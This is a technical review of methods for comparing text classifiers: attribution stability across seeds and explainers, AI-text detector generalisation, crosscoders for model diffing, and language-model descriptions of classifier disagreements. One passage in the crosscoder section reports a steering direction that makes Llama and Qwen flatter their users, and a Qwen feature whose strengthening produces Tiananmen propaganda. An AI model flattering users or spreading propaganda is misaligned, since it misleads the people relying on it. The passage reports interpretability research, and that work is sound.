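Spearman's correlation gives the two swaps equal weight, while Jaccard overlap and RBO differ in which swap they weight more heavily. A developer should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results. Jaccard overlap suits a tool that shows users an unordered list of top words, while RBO is better if the top-ranked word matters most.

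### What to compare an overlap with

An overlap of 0.43 can reflect strong agreement or just chance, depending on text length. In an eight-word text, two random top-five lists share about three words on average. In a 20-word text, random lists share three or more words only about 7% of the time.

Chance is also a weak baseline, because any two classifiers trained on similar texts will probably agree more than random lists do. The overlap between two copies of the same classifier is a better baseline. If two copies also have an overlap of 0.43, then an overlap of 0.43 between two different classifiers is no evidence that they differ.

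The attribution method can cause some of the disagreement by itself. Hwang and colleagues studied this on tabular data, where each case is a row of features such as income or age. They used a form of SHAP that fills in missing features from 100 randomly chosen rows, and ran it five times on each model. For one neural network that predicted whether borrowers would have trouble repaying, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs on the same borrower.

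The choice of measure strongly affected how stable these explanations seemed. Hwang and colleagues set a reference level for rankings by simulating random changes to a shared ranking. For the same network, the difference between top-three lists exceeded this level in 49% of comparisons. When they measured the distance between the scores themselves, almost no comparisons exceeded the corresponding level. Small changes in scores can reorder features with similar scores. The levels depend on the simulations' assumptions, and the researchers call them pragmatic yardsticks.

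Making the attribution method more stable may not solve the problem. Replacing the random rows with a few cluster averages made repeated runs agree much better. But on the same credit data, 78 to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on all the training rows by more than the reference level.

Word attributions often use a fixed placeholder instead of random rows, which removes the variation caused by choosing rows at random. Kernel SHAP still samples combinations of words in long texts, so its scores can differ between runs, and it's worth running it twice on one classifier before comparing two classifiers. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same result each time.

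### Classifiers that differ only in their random start

Training is also partly random. Developers who adapt a pretrained language model such as BERT to classification usually add new final layers with random starting values. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in these values. They used four language models and four datasets, including film reviews and financial headlines, and compared the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in each text.

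They also compared each trained classifier with a version whose final layers were randomly initialized and left untrained. The table shows the Jaccard overlap, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens in a long text would have an overlap of about 0.14.

| Attribution method | Two trained copies | Trained copy and version with random final layers |
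|---|---|---|
| plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The trained copies agreed much more than random selections would, but far from perfectly. For one film-review sentence, both copies predicted "positive", yet their six top tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common, an overlap of 0.20.

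With plain gradients, a trained copy's explanations resembled those of the version with random final layers as much as those of the other trained copy. High overlap between gradient explanations is therefore weak evidence that two classifiers learned the same thing from their training data. Kernel SHAP distinguished the other trained copy from the randomized version much better.

The version that Zafar and colleagues call untrained kept the language model from the trained classifier, so both versions processed words in the same way up to the final layers, and some of the overlap may be faithful. The two trained copies also shared a lot, since they started from the same language model and training changed at most its last two layers. Classifiers that share less could well differ more.

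The trained copies gave the same label to 88 to 98% of the texts, and the researchers describe them as almost functionally equivalent. But classifiers that assign the same labels can still produce different outputs. Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so apart from sampling noise, different SHAP scores mean that the classifiers behave differently on some inputs, perhaps only when words are missing. For example, if a review contains five phrases praising a film, two classifiers could label it positive based on different phrases and disagree only when some of those phrases are removed. Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy as one cause of their results.

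### A class marked only by an absent word

How much explanations vary between copies also depends on the label. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a classifier for each of several tasks. In their simplest task, every sentence had ten words and contained the name "John" if it belonged to one class or "James" if it belonged to the other.

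The researchers selected 100 copies with equivalent accuracy and explained them on sentences that all the copies labelled alike. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a deterministic method that traces the output back through the network to the words. For each copy, they computed the correlation between its word scores and the average scores of the other 99, then averaged these correlations. The average was close to 1 for both classes because almost all of the score went to the name. Shuffling the words in the sentences lowered it slightly.

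They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. A classifier could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John". The method can only score words that are present, so it could not attribute the decision to any word in these sentences.

Unrelated explanations would have had a correlation of about zero, so the copies' explanations still had something in common. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replaced word tended to score highest. Kamp and colleagues found a similar preference for certain positions in classifiers trained on random labels.

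A correlation of 0.7 with an average also overstates how well two individual copies agree, because averaging removes much of the variation. If all the copies vary equally around a common pattern, the correlation between any two of them is about 0.5.

Harmless comments may be such a class, since they often have only the absence of abuse in common. Two toxicity classifiers could then seem to differ more on harmless comments than on toxic ones, even if they had learned the same rule. A developer should therefore measure the variation between copies separately for each label.

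Stability also depends on the task. Loncour and colleagues found a larger difference in stability between two real tasks than between the classes in their artificial one. One real task was separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, and the other was separating news articles from opinion pieces. They suggest the difference arises because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the articles were also longer and in French. A reference level from one task may therefore be wrong for another.

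### Separating the sources of a difference

The explanations of two classifiers can differ because of the training data, the architecture (the type and structure of the model), the random start or the explainer. To measure one of these, a developer changes it and keeps the others fixed:

| Source | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| explainer | the random seed of the attribution method, or the method itself | the trained classifier |
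| random start | the random seed used in training | data, architecture and explainer |
| architecture | the type of model | data and explainer |
| training data | the dataset | architecture and explainer |

The last two comparisons need several training runs per condition, because a new architecture or dataset also brings a new random start. The effect of the change is then the amount by which similarity drops between conditions:

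gap = average similarity within conditions − average similarity between conditions

Suppose a developer trains five copies each of classifiers A and B. The average overlap is 0.68 between copies of A and 0.64 between copies of B, so the average for copies of the same classifier is 0.66. If copies of A and B overlap by 0.61, the gap is only 0.05, and most of the disagreement would occur without changing the classifier. If they overlap by 0.30, the gap is 0.36.

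To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the developer can regroup the ten copies at random and recompute the gap. There are 126 ways to divide ten copies into two groups of five. If the real grouping has the largest gap, the probability of this by chance is 1/126, or about 0.8%. With three copies of each classifier there are only ten groupings, so the test can't give a probability below 10%. Treating all the pairs of copies as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because each copy appears in several pairs.

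When comparing training datasets, the copies within a condition should also train on different random samples from the same source. Otherwise, a difference between two datasets may only reflect which texts were sampled.

Results on tabular data suggest that neither the explainer nor the training seed is safe to ignore. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed generally mattered more on their two smaller datasets, of 392 and 988 rows, while the explainer mattered more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. They couldn't control all the randomness inside SHAP, so they don't attribute all the explainer's variation to the choice of background rows.

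Kamp and colleagues found that attribution methods gave different explanations for the same text classifiers, which also suggests that the explainer can be a source of difference.

### The Explanation Lottery

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) examines how architecture affects explanations. The paper calls it an "Explanation Lottery" when two models make the same prediction but the rank correlation between their attributions is below 0.5.

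All 24 datasets in the main study are tabular. The paper classes two of them as language data, but these consist of fixed lists of numerical features. On each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained a linear model (logistic regression) and four tree-based models, which classify cases through a series of splits such as "income above 30,000". The comparison used only cases that all five models gave the same label, on average 68.3% of the test cases.

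In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. A further comparison added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
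| linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families, but for neural networks the difference was small. This matters for text because most current text classifiers are neural networks. If two copies of one network have a correlation of 0.55, a developer who finds a correlation of 0.51 between two different neural architectures would have little reason to blame the low correlation on the architecture.

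Thackshanaramana regards a control experiment as the strongest evidence that model family causes the disagreement. With identical training and test data, two XGBoost models (a tree-based type) with different random seeds correlated at exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression correlated at 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The control rules out the choice of data split as an explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show that training randomness is unimportant in general. The figures for neural networks suggest that it often matters.

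The main study also used a different explainer for each model family. It used an exact version of SHAP designed for trees on the tree-based models, and Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples on the logistic regression. Sampling noise was small, but the two versions may treat missing features differently. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME for every model, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear fit, which makes the classifiers look more alike. Using one explainer for all the models may also have removed part of the gap.

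Correlated features also account for some of the disagreement. For predictions of income from census data, XGBoost mostly ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. XGBoost could still have used information about sex, because the relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife". An auditor who concluded from the rankings that only logistic regression used sex could therefore be wrong.

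Thackshanaramana states several reservations. The main results cover only tabular data with two labels, and a preliminary test on images of digits lacked the main study's controls. The gap is smaller with LIME, so the 35.4% figure may be partly specific to SHAP. The disagreement between neural networks doesn't fit the paper's account well, and Thackshanaramana calls this a limitation. It is also unknown whether the result extends to language models.

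For text, a developer could also try the study's method of averaging the correlation between every pair of candidate models on a single case. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these percentages, so they may need adjusting elsewhere.

### Detectors of AI-written text

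In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) compare explanations to argue that detectors learn the peculiarities of their training data. They trained four types of classifier on two collections of human-written and AI-written texts, PAN CLEF and COLING. The classifiers' inputs were 30 measurements of each text, such as its number of paragraphs and variety of vocabulary, rather than the words themselves.

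The table shows F1 multiplied by 100. Each row compares two detectors on the same test texts.

| Test texts | Classifier | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | support vector machine | 97.34 | 78.05 |
| PAN CLEF | XGBoost | 96.94 | 78.56 |
| PAN CLEF | random forest | 95.82 | 79.95 |
| PAN CLEF | logistic regression | 95.48 | 82.84 |
| COLING | support vector machine | 76.79 | 76.59 |
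| COLING | XGBoost | 78.53 | 67.23 |
| COLING | random forest | 80.25 | 74.86 |
| COLING | logistic regression | 75.50 | 76.53 |

Pudasaini and colleagues emphasise that detectors trained on PAN CLEF did much worse on COLING. But two of the four classifiers did hardly any better on COLING, or even slightly worse, when they were trained on COLING itself. Their low scores on COLING therefore seem to come from the difficulty of the collection rather than a failure to transfer.

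The researchers also suggest that COLING's variety may produce more robust detectors, because those trained on it had an F1 of about 80 on PAN CLEF. That score is weak evidence that the detectors could recognise AI-written text, because a detector that labels every text as AI-written would score almost as high. Its recall would be 1 and its precision would equal the share s of AI-written texts, so its F1 would be 2s/(1 + s), or about 78 on PAN CLEF (about 64% AI-written) and 77 on COLING (63%). Three of the four COLING-trained detectors scored within two points of 78 on PAN CLEF. The COLING-trained random forest also labelled 74% of COLING's human-written texts as AI-written.

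### Do corpus-specific cues explain the failure?

SHAP ranked different features highest for the two collections. For PAN CLEF, the top feature was the diversity of parts of speech (nouns, verbs and so on). For COLING, the top two were the number of paragraphs and the compression ratio, which measures how much a text shrinks when compressed. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors fail on new texts because they learn patterns specific to one dataset.

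The rankings differ partly because the researchers selected 30 of 38 features separately for each collection, so some features were available to only one group of detectors. But at least 22 features were available to both groups, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Many of the features are also closely related. Word count, character count and the number of different words all grow with text length, which also affects the compression ratio. Two detectors could both rely on length while SHAP gives most of the credit to a different measure of it in each. Adding up the scores of related features, as for synonyms, would reduce this problem.

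The leading features aren't clearly specific to one collection either. The table shows their averages, including those for Ghostbuster, a third collection used only for testing.

| Feature | PAN CLEF, human / AI | COLING, human / AI | Ghostbuster, human / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| part-of-speech diversity | 2.32 / 2.19 | 11.99 / 11.97 | 13.09 / 12.67 |
| number of paragraphs | 26.4 / 17.9 | 7.1 / 3.8 | 12.6 / 9.1 |
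| compression ratio | 0.489 / 0.482 | 0.591 / 0.542 | 0.485 / 0.463 |

All three features are higher on average for human-written texts in every collection, but their overall level and the size of the difference vary. A detector could therefore correctly learn that higher values suggest human writing and still fail because it learned the wrong cutoff.

The figures for part-of-speech diversity also suggest a measurement error. The paper defines this feature as an entropy, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of words in a text. An average COLING text has about 260 words, so its entropy could be at most about 8 bits even if every word were a different part of speech, but the reported value is 12. The researchers probably calculated the feature differently for PAN CLEF than for the other two collections. If so, PAN CLEF detectors that relied on it could fail on those collections because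 of the calculation, regardless of how people or language models write.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion. The best single PAN CLEF detector had an average F1 of 64.0 on Ghostbuster, but a combination of all four types of PAN CLEF detector reached 94.61. If the detectors had learned only the peculiarities of PAN CLEF, combining them shouldn't have helped this much. The paper doesn't report the other three detectors' individual scores on Ghostbuster, so the failure may have been limited to one type of classifier.

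The researchers also don't report how much the SHAP rankings changed when they retrained a detector on another sample from the same collection, although cross-validation showed that F1 on PAN CLEF was stable. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the two rankings is due to the collections.

Finally, nobody tested the suspected cues by changing them. The error analysis supports the claim that the COLING random forest uses paragraph count. The human-written texts it mistook for AI had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for those it labelled correctly. But these were errors on COLING's own texts, so they don't explain failures on other collections. A direct test would be to remove the paragraph breaks from every text, retrain the detectors and check whether the loss on the other collection shrinks.

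In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) looked for the causes of similar failures without using attributions. Their detectors, which used the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa, were almost perfect on familiar kinds of text. But when detectors trained on scientific abstracts were tested on news articles, their accuracy fell as low as 57%, where guessing would give 50%. For each of 80 linguistic features, the researchers measured how the difference between human-written and AI-written texts changed from the training data to the test data. They correlated these changes with accuracy.

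When the test texts came from a different dataset, no feature had a significant correlation after correction for the number of tests. The researchers infer that the loss probably comes from a broad shift in the texts rather than one dominant cue. However, their test could have missed some cues because it distinguishes increases in a feature from decreases. If both lowered accuracy equally, the two effects would cancel out.

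When the test texts came from a different language model, many features did correlate significantly with accuracy, and the correlations differed between the two types of detector. Changes in the use of "it" had a correlation of 0.385 with accuracy for RoBERTa and 0.236 for DeBERTa. Xia and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the detectors rely on different features. But they don't report repeated training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance. A correlation with accuracy also doesn't show that a detector uses the word. As the researchers acknowledge, establishing a cause would require controlled changes to the texts.

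## Comparing models through shared internal features and verbal descriptions

Attributions can suggest that two classifiers rely on different words, but they don't show whether the classifiers represent the same meanings internally. Comparing internal features could show this, but separately trained models don't share a numbering for their features. If an SAE trained on classifier A has an insult feature at position 512, position 512 in classifier B's SAE might respond to dates, and B's insult feature, if it has one, could be at any position.

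A developer could train the two SAEs and then look for pairs of features that are active on the same texts. But SAE training is partly random, so one SAE might have a single insult feature where the other has three. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) expect this randomness to make matching difficult even between layers of the same model. Their alternative, the crosscoder, learns one list of features for both models at once.

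### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads and rebuilds the activations of two models. Both models process the same text and produce activation vectors hᴬ and hᴮ, which can have different sizes. The encoder combines them into one activation for each feature j:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼᴬ · hᴬ + eⱼᴮ · hᴮ + cⱼ)

Here eⱼᴬ and eⱼᴮ are learned vectors and cⱼ is a constant. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activations from the shared list:

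ĥᴬ = bᴬ + Σ fⱼ dⱼᴬ  and  ĥᴮ = bᴮ + Σ fⱼ dⱼᴮ

Feature 512 is therefore active on the same texts for both models, but it can point in a different direction in each. Training minimises the average of

‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ · Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

The last term is the sparsity penalty. It charges for each model's decoder vector separately, so a feature that helps to rebuild only A's activations is cheapest if its vector for B shrinks to zero. The lengths (norms) of the two vectors then indicate which model the feature belongs to:

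relative norm = ‖dⱼᴬ‖ / (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

Suppose a feature has decoder norms of 1.0 for A and 0.05 for B. When its activation is 2, it adds a vector of length 2 to A's reconstruction and one of length 0.1 to B's. Its relative norm is 1.0/(1.0 + 0.05), or 0.95. In tests on synthetic data, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counted features above 0.8 as specific to A, those below 0.2 as specific to B and the rest as shared, so this feature is specific to A. A feature with norms of 1.0 and 0.9 has a relative norm of 0.53 and is shared. The comparison makes sense only if the two models' activations are on a similar scale, so developers usually rescale them first.

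Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that model-specific features tend to be active more often and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

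### Shared features that look model-specific

The three clear groups may result partly from the sparsity penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

In the first, the penalty shrinks a short decoder vector to zero. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 whenever it is active, and its correct decoder norms are 0.3 for model A and 0.1 for model B. Its relative norm should be 0.75, which counts as shared. If λ is 0.2, the crosscoder learns the norm d for B that minimises (0.1 − d)² + 0.2d, which is d = 0. The same calculation gives 0.2 for A, so the relative norm is 1 and the feature seems to be absent from B.

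In the second case, the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. A shared feature with activation α and a norm of 1 in each model adds α(1 + 1) = 2α to the penalty. Two separate features, one for A alone and one for B alone, each with the same activation and norm, also add 2α and reconstruct the activations equally well. The penalty therefore does not push the crosscoder toward the shared feature.

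Minder and colleagues test for both problems with a method they call Latent Scaling. For a feature that seems specific to A, they find the multiple β of its vector dⱼᴬ that best fits B's activations, do the same for A's activations, and divide:

ν = β for B / β for A

A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to A, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in B. To distinguish shrunken features from split ones, the ratio is also computed separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. A shrunken feature shows up in what the crosscoder missed in B, while a split feature shows up in what other features rebuilt.

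The study compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model failed the test.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs, k per input on average. A split concept now takes up two of these activations instead of one, and nothing pushes short decoder vectors towards zero. With this design, most of the features that seemed specific to the chat model passed the test.

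The researchers also checked whether the features mattered to the model's behaviour. They added chat-specific features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features with the most one-sided norms. Near the start of a response, adding the more one-sided half of these features reduced the difference in predictions by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, the more one-sided half did no better than the other, so the norms were a poor guide to which features mattered.

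Even with the better crosscoder, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour between the models over full responses as the part it did reconstruct. The crosscoder also couldn't distinguish a new concept from an old one that had become active on different inputs.

### Models with different architectures

The fixed budget also biases a crosscoder toward shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over a feature that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. The crosscoder may therefore leave out the differences that a developer wants to find.

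Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves some features for each model. Of its 131,072 features, 5% can reconstruct only model A's activations, 5% only model B's, and the other 90% both. According to the paper, they were the first to use a crosscoder to compare language models with different architectures. One pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to align the tokens. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and "9", the procedure extends the shorter piece until the texts match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts. The researchers then trained the crosscoder on 100 million of these pairs from the models' middle layers.

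The researchers checked the method in several ways:

- **Alignment:** They took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and translated it into Qwen's activations through the shared features. Adding the translated direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way.
- **Known answers:** On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, about 5% of them specific to one model, the new design found more of the model-specific concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. It usually also produced more false alarms.
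- **Transfer:** They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to move each feature to the other model. A language model then judged how similarly the feature changed the two models' answers. Features from the reserved places more often failed to transfer than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder.

The transfer test is the main evidence on real models, but a feature could also fail it because the linear map is poor. The map minimises average error, so it may handle rare features badly even when both models have them.

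In Qwen, the crosscoder found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening this feature made the model produce propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. In Llama, the crosscoder found a feature for American exceptionalism. A second comparison found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers hadn't known about that difference beforehand, so it is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences.

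These examples are selected successes. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the model-specific features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screening step. Results also varied across three training runs with different random seeds. The feature for Communist Party alignment appeared in all three, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

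The number of model-specific features is also uninformative, because the developer sets it in advance. Two identical models would still each have about 6,550 reserved features. The researchers point out that a feature found only in Qwen doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it in another form.

### What text classifiers would need

All of these studies concern models that generate text. Applying a crosscoder to two classifiers would require a different test of whether a feature matters. A developer would change the feature and measure the effect on the logit for "toxic", rather than judge how generated answers change.

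For linear probes, this effect follows directly from the crosscoder. If a probe on model A has the weight vector wᴬ, feature j contributes

fⱼ · (wᴬ · dⱼᴬ)

to its score, and the same formula applies to B. Suppose an insult feature has a decoder norm of 1 in both models, but wᴬ · dⱼᴬ is 2.0 and wᴮ · dⱼᴮ is 0.1. The relative norm is 0.5, so the feature counts as shared, yet it moves A's score twenty times as much as B's. Decoder norms show whether a model represents something, and the classifier's weights show whether it uses it. If both probes read the same layer of the same language model, a crosscoder is unnecessary, because a single SAE provides features for both.

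A fully trained classifier has more layers after the activations, so the developer would have to edit the feature and run those layers again. Many classifiers also reduce each text to a single vector before assigning a label. At that point a text provides only one pair of activations instead of one pair per token, so the crosscoder would need far more texts.

Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model, such as BERT, may be especially difficult to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their design did not work well in a similar situation, preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version. As with attributions, comparing two copies of one classifier that differ only in their random seed would provide a baseline.

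A feature can also appear more widely shared than it is. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper on crosscoders that span the layers of a single model, found features whose decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers although only one or two layers determined their activation. If the same happens between models, a feature could look shared when only one classifier's activations drive it.

### Describing differences in words

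A developer can also compare classifiers without looking inside them, by asking a language model to describe where their predictions differ. Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025), in *VERBA*, tested this on tables of data:

1. Run both classifiers on a sample of rows.
2. Give a language model the rows, the names of the columns and both sets of predictions. Ask it to describe where the classifiers agree and disagree, including the ranges of values involved.
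3. Give the description to a second language model, along with new rows and one classifier's predictions for them. Ask it to predict what the other classifier will say.
4. Repeat step 3 with the classifiers swapped, and average the results.

The third step tests whether the description contains usable information, so a fluent but wrong description should score badly.

Doda and colleagues created pairs of classifiers whose accuracies were within five percentage points of each other, mostly by adding random noise to a trained model's internal numbers. The table shows results for pairs that disagreed on 20 to 25% of rows. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the descriptions. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

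| Classifiers | Dataset | Correct where they disagree | Correct where they agree | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | blood donation | 64% | 83% | 78–79% |
| decision trees | blood donation | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| small neural networks | blood donation | 66% | 86% | 81–82% |
| decision trees | car ratings | 58% | 71% | 68% |
| decision trees, with their rules in the prompt | blood donation | 75% | 94% | 89–90% |

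The overall figures should be compared with what the second language model could score without using the description. It sees one classifier's predictions and could copy them, which would be right 75 to 80% of the time because the classifiers agree on that share of rows. With most of the descriptions of blood-donation classifiers, the model did little better than this, and with the one for car ratings it did worse.

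However, copying gets every disagreement wrong, and developers want to understand the disagreements. The blood data have two labels, so a model that gave the same answer for a row whichever classifier it was predicting would be right exactly half the time on disagreements. With the descriptions, accuracy on disagreements was 64 to 75%, which suggests that the descriptions captured part of the difference between the classifiers. A stricter control would give the second model everything except the description.

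Another experiment is closer to the problem of diagnosing training data. The researchers trained one classifier on the original blood-donation data and another on a copy with the sign reversed for a quarter of the values in one column. For logistic regression, descriptions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led to correct predictions on 82% and 88% of the disagreements. A single large fault in the data may be easier to describe than random noise spread over the whole model.

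### From tables to text

The tables in these tests had between four and eight named columns, so a description could take the form "the second model says yes more often when the last donation was recent". Texts have no such columns, so the language model has to invent the properties as well as find the pattern. If the texts are long, fewer examples also fit in the prompt. For the blood data, the first language model received about 157 rows, of which only 31 to 39 were disagreements at the level shown in the table. The language models all date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

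Doda and colleagues describe a related method for text, BehaviorBox, which Tjuatja and Neubig introduced in 2025. It uses an SAE to find groups of texts on which one language model does better than another, then labels each group. The groups can be as specific as a type of formatting or sentence structure. BehaviorBox compares language models, but its general approach should also work for classifiers, since a developer can group texts by which classifier gets them right.

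In a simpler version for toxicity, the developer would collect the comments that only classifier A flags and those that only classifier B flags, then ask a language model how the two groups differ. The description might be "A flags comments that quote an insult to criticise it". The developer would then test this description on new comments. Ravuru and Srivastava's method of writing each proposed pattern as a short program would help, because a program can count how often the pattern occurs in each group without using another language model to judge.

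### Internal differences and different outputs

A crosscoder uses the models' activations, so it can find differences that have not yet affected any label in the test data. For example, two classifiers might agree on every available comment even though only one represents whether an insult is a quotation. A description based on outputs would miss this difference. But the crosscoder may also find thousands of differences that never affect a label, so the developer has to test which differences matter for the labels.

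Verbal descriptions start from differences that certainly affect labels, and they need no access to either model's internals. But they don't identify a cause. If A flags more quoted insults than B, A's training data may lack harmless quotations, its annotators may have labelled quotations as toxic, or A may have a lower threshold and flag more of everything. The last possibility is easy to check by setting both thresholds so that the classifiers flag the same share of comments.

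If the difference remains, the developer can use a crosscoder to look for features that are unusually active in the disputed comments, then weaken each one in A and see whether A's labels change. This narrows the search from every model-specific feature to those involved in a known disagreement. The search should also include shared features, because both classifiers may represent quotation but weight it differently.

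## What explanations imply about performance on new data

Three toy toxicity classifiers show how much an explanation can reveal about texts that nobody has collected yet:

A: logit = 4x₁ − 2

B: logit = 4x₂ − 2

C: logit = 4x₁ − 2 − 4x₃

Here x₁ is 1 if a comment contains "idiot" and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ and x₃ do the same for "loser" and "quote". Suppose every available comment contains both "idiot" and "loser" or neither, and none contains "quote". All three classifiers then give a probability of 0.88 to comments with the two insults and 0.12 to the rest, so their results are identical on any test set drawn from these comments.

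| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletion score of "idiot" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| deletion score of "loser" | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| probability of toxic for a new comment with "idiot" and "quote" but not "loser" | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Deleting words separates A from B because it creates comments with only one of the insults, which the data lack. An explanation can therefore distinguish models that a test set can't. But deleting words never adds the word "quote", so A and C get identical explanations even though they disagree about the new comment. B and C get different explanations but agree about it. An explanation gives no information about patterns that occur in neither the texts nor their altered versions.

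It also doesn't show which classifier is right. A is right if the new comment is "you can quote me, he's an idiot", but B and C are right if it is "I quote: 'idiot'. Please ban him".

A developer could find the −4 for "quote" by reading the weights of classifiers this small, but a neural network has no such list of words and weights. C couldn't have learned anything about "quote" from the available comments, but a real model may have learned such a rule from an earlier dataset or when its language model was pretrained.

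### What each intervention establishes

If the developer thought of the word "quote", inserting it into an available comment with both insults would distinguish A from C, because C's probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.12. Editing texts is usually the easiest way to follow up an explanation, but some questions can only be answered with three other steps that take more work.

| Step | What a clear effect establishes | What remains unknown |
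|---|---|---|
| edit words in the input | the classifier uses those words in those texts | whether using them is a mistake, and what happens in other texts |
| remove an internal feature | the output depends on that feature | whether the removal damaged something else, and whether the classifier now generalises better |
| change the training data and retrain | the new data changed the classifier's behaviour | whether an improvement extends beyond the test texts |
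| test on an independent dataset | how well the classifier does on that dataset | why, and how well it will do elsewhere |

Retraining also needs a control that adds the same number of new texts about relevant meanings that the training data already cover. Li and colleagues' experiments lacked this control.

Only the last step directly measures performance on new data, so it often makes sense to do it first to see whether there is a problem worth explaining. Once a developer uses the dataset to choose a fix, for example by reading its errors and adding training texts to correct them, the dataset is no longer independent, and a better score on it is weak evidence about performance on any other source.

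### Why removing a feature may change nothing

Suppose two internal features, u and v, both respond to email formatting, and a classifier computes

logit = 4 · max(u, v) − 2

On an email, u and v are both 1 and the logit is 2. Removing either one leaves the logit at 2, but removing both lowers it to −2. Testing the features one at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, even though the formatting decides the label. The same happens with a comment that contains two insults when one would be enough.

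Refitting can also hide a feature's role. A probe with the score 2u + 2v − 2 loses 2 points when u disappears. But if the developer refits it on v alone, it can learn 4v − 2, which gives the same outputs whenever u and v are equal. This kind of redundancy could explain why removing 14 flagged features from Fomin's probe changed so little.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) acknowledge a related limitation of their method in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. When the data contain several shortcuts, making a model rely less on some can make it rely more on the others.

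Redundancy doesn't explain every failed removal. If a classifier trained to recognise the source can't do so after the removal, and results on new data still don't improve, the suspected shortcut probably wasn't the main problem.

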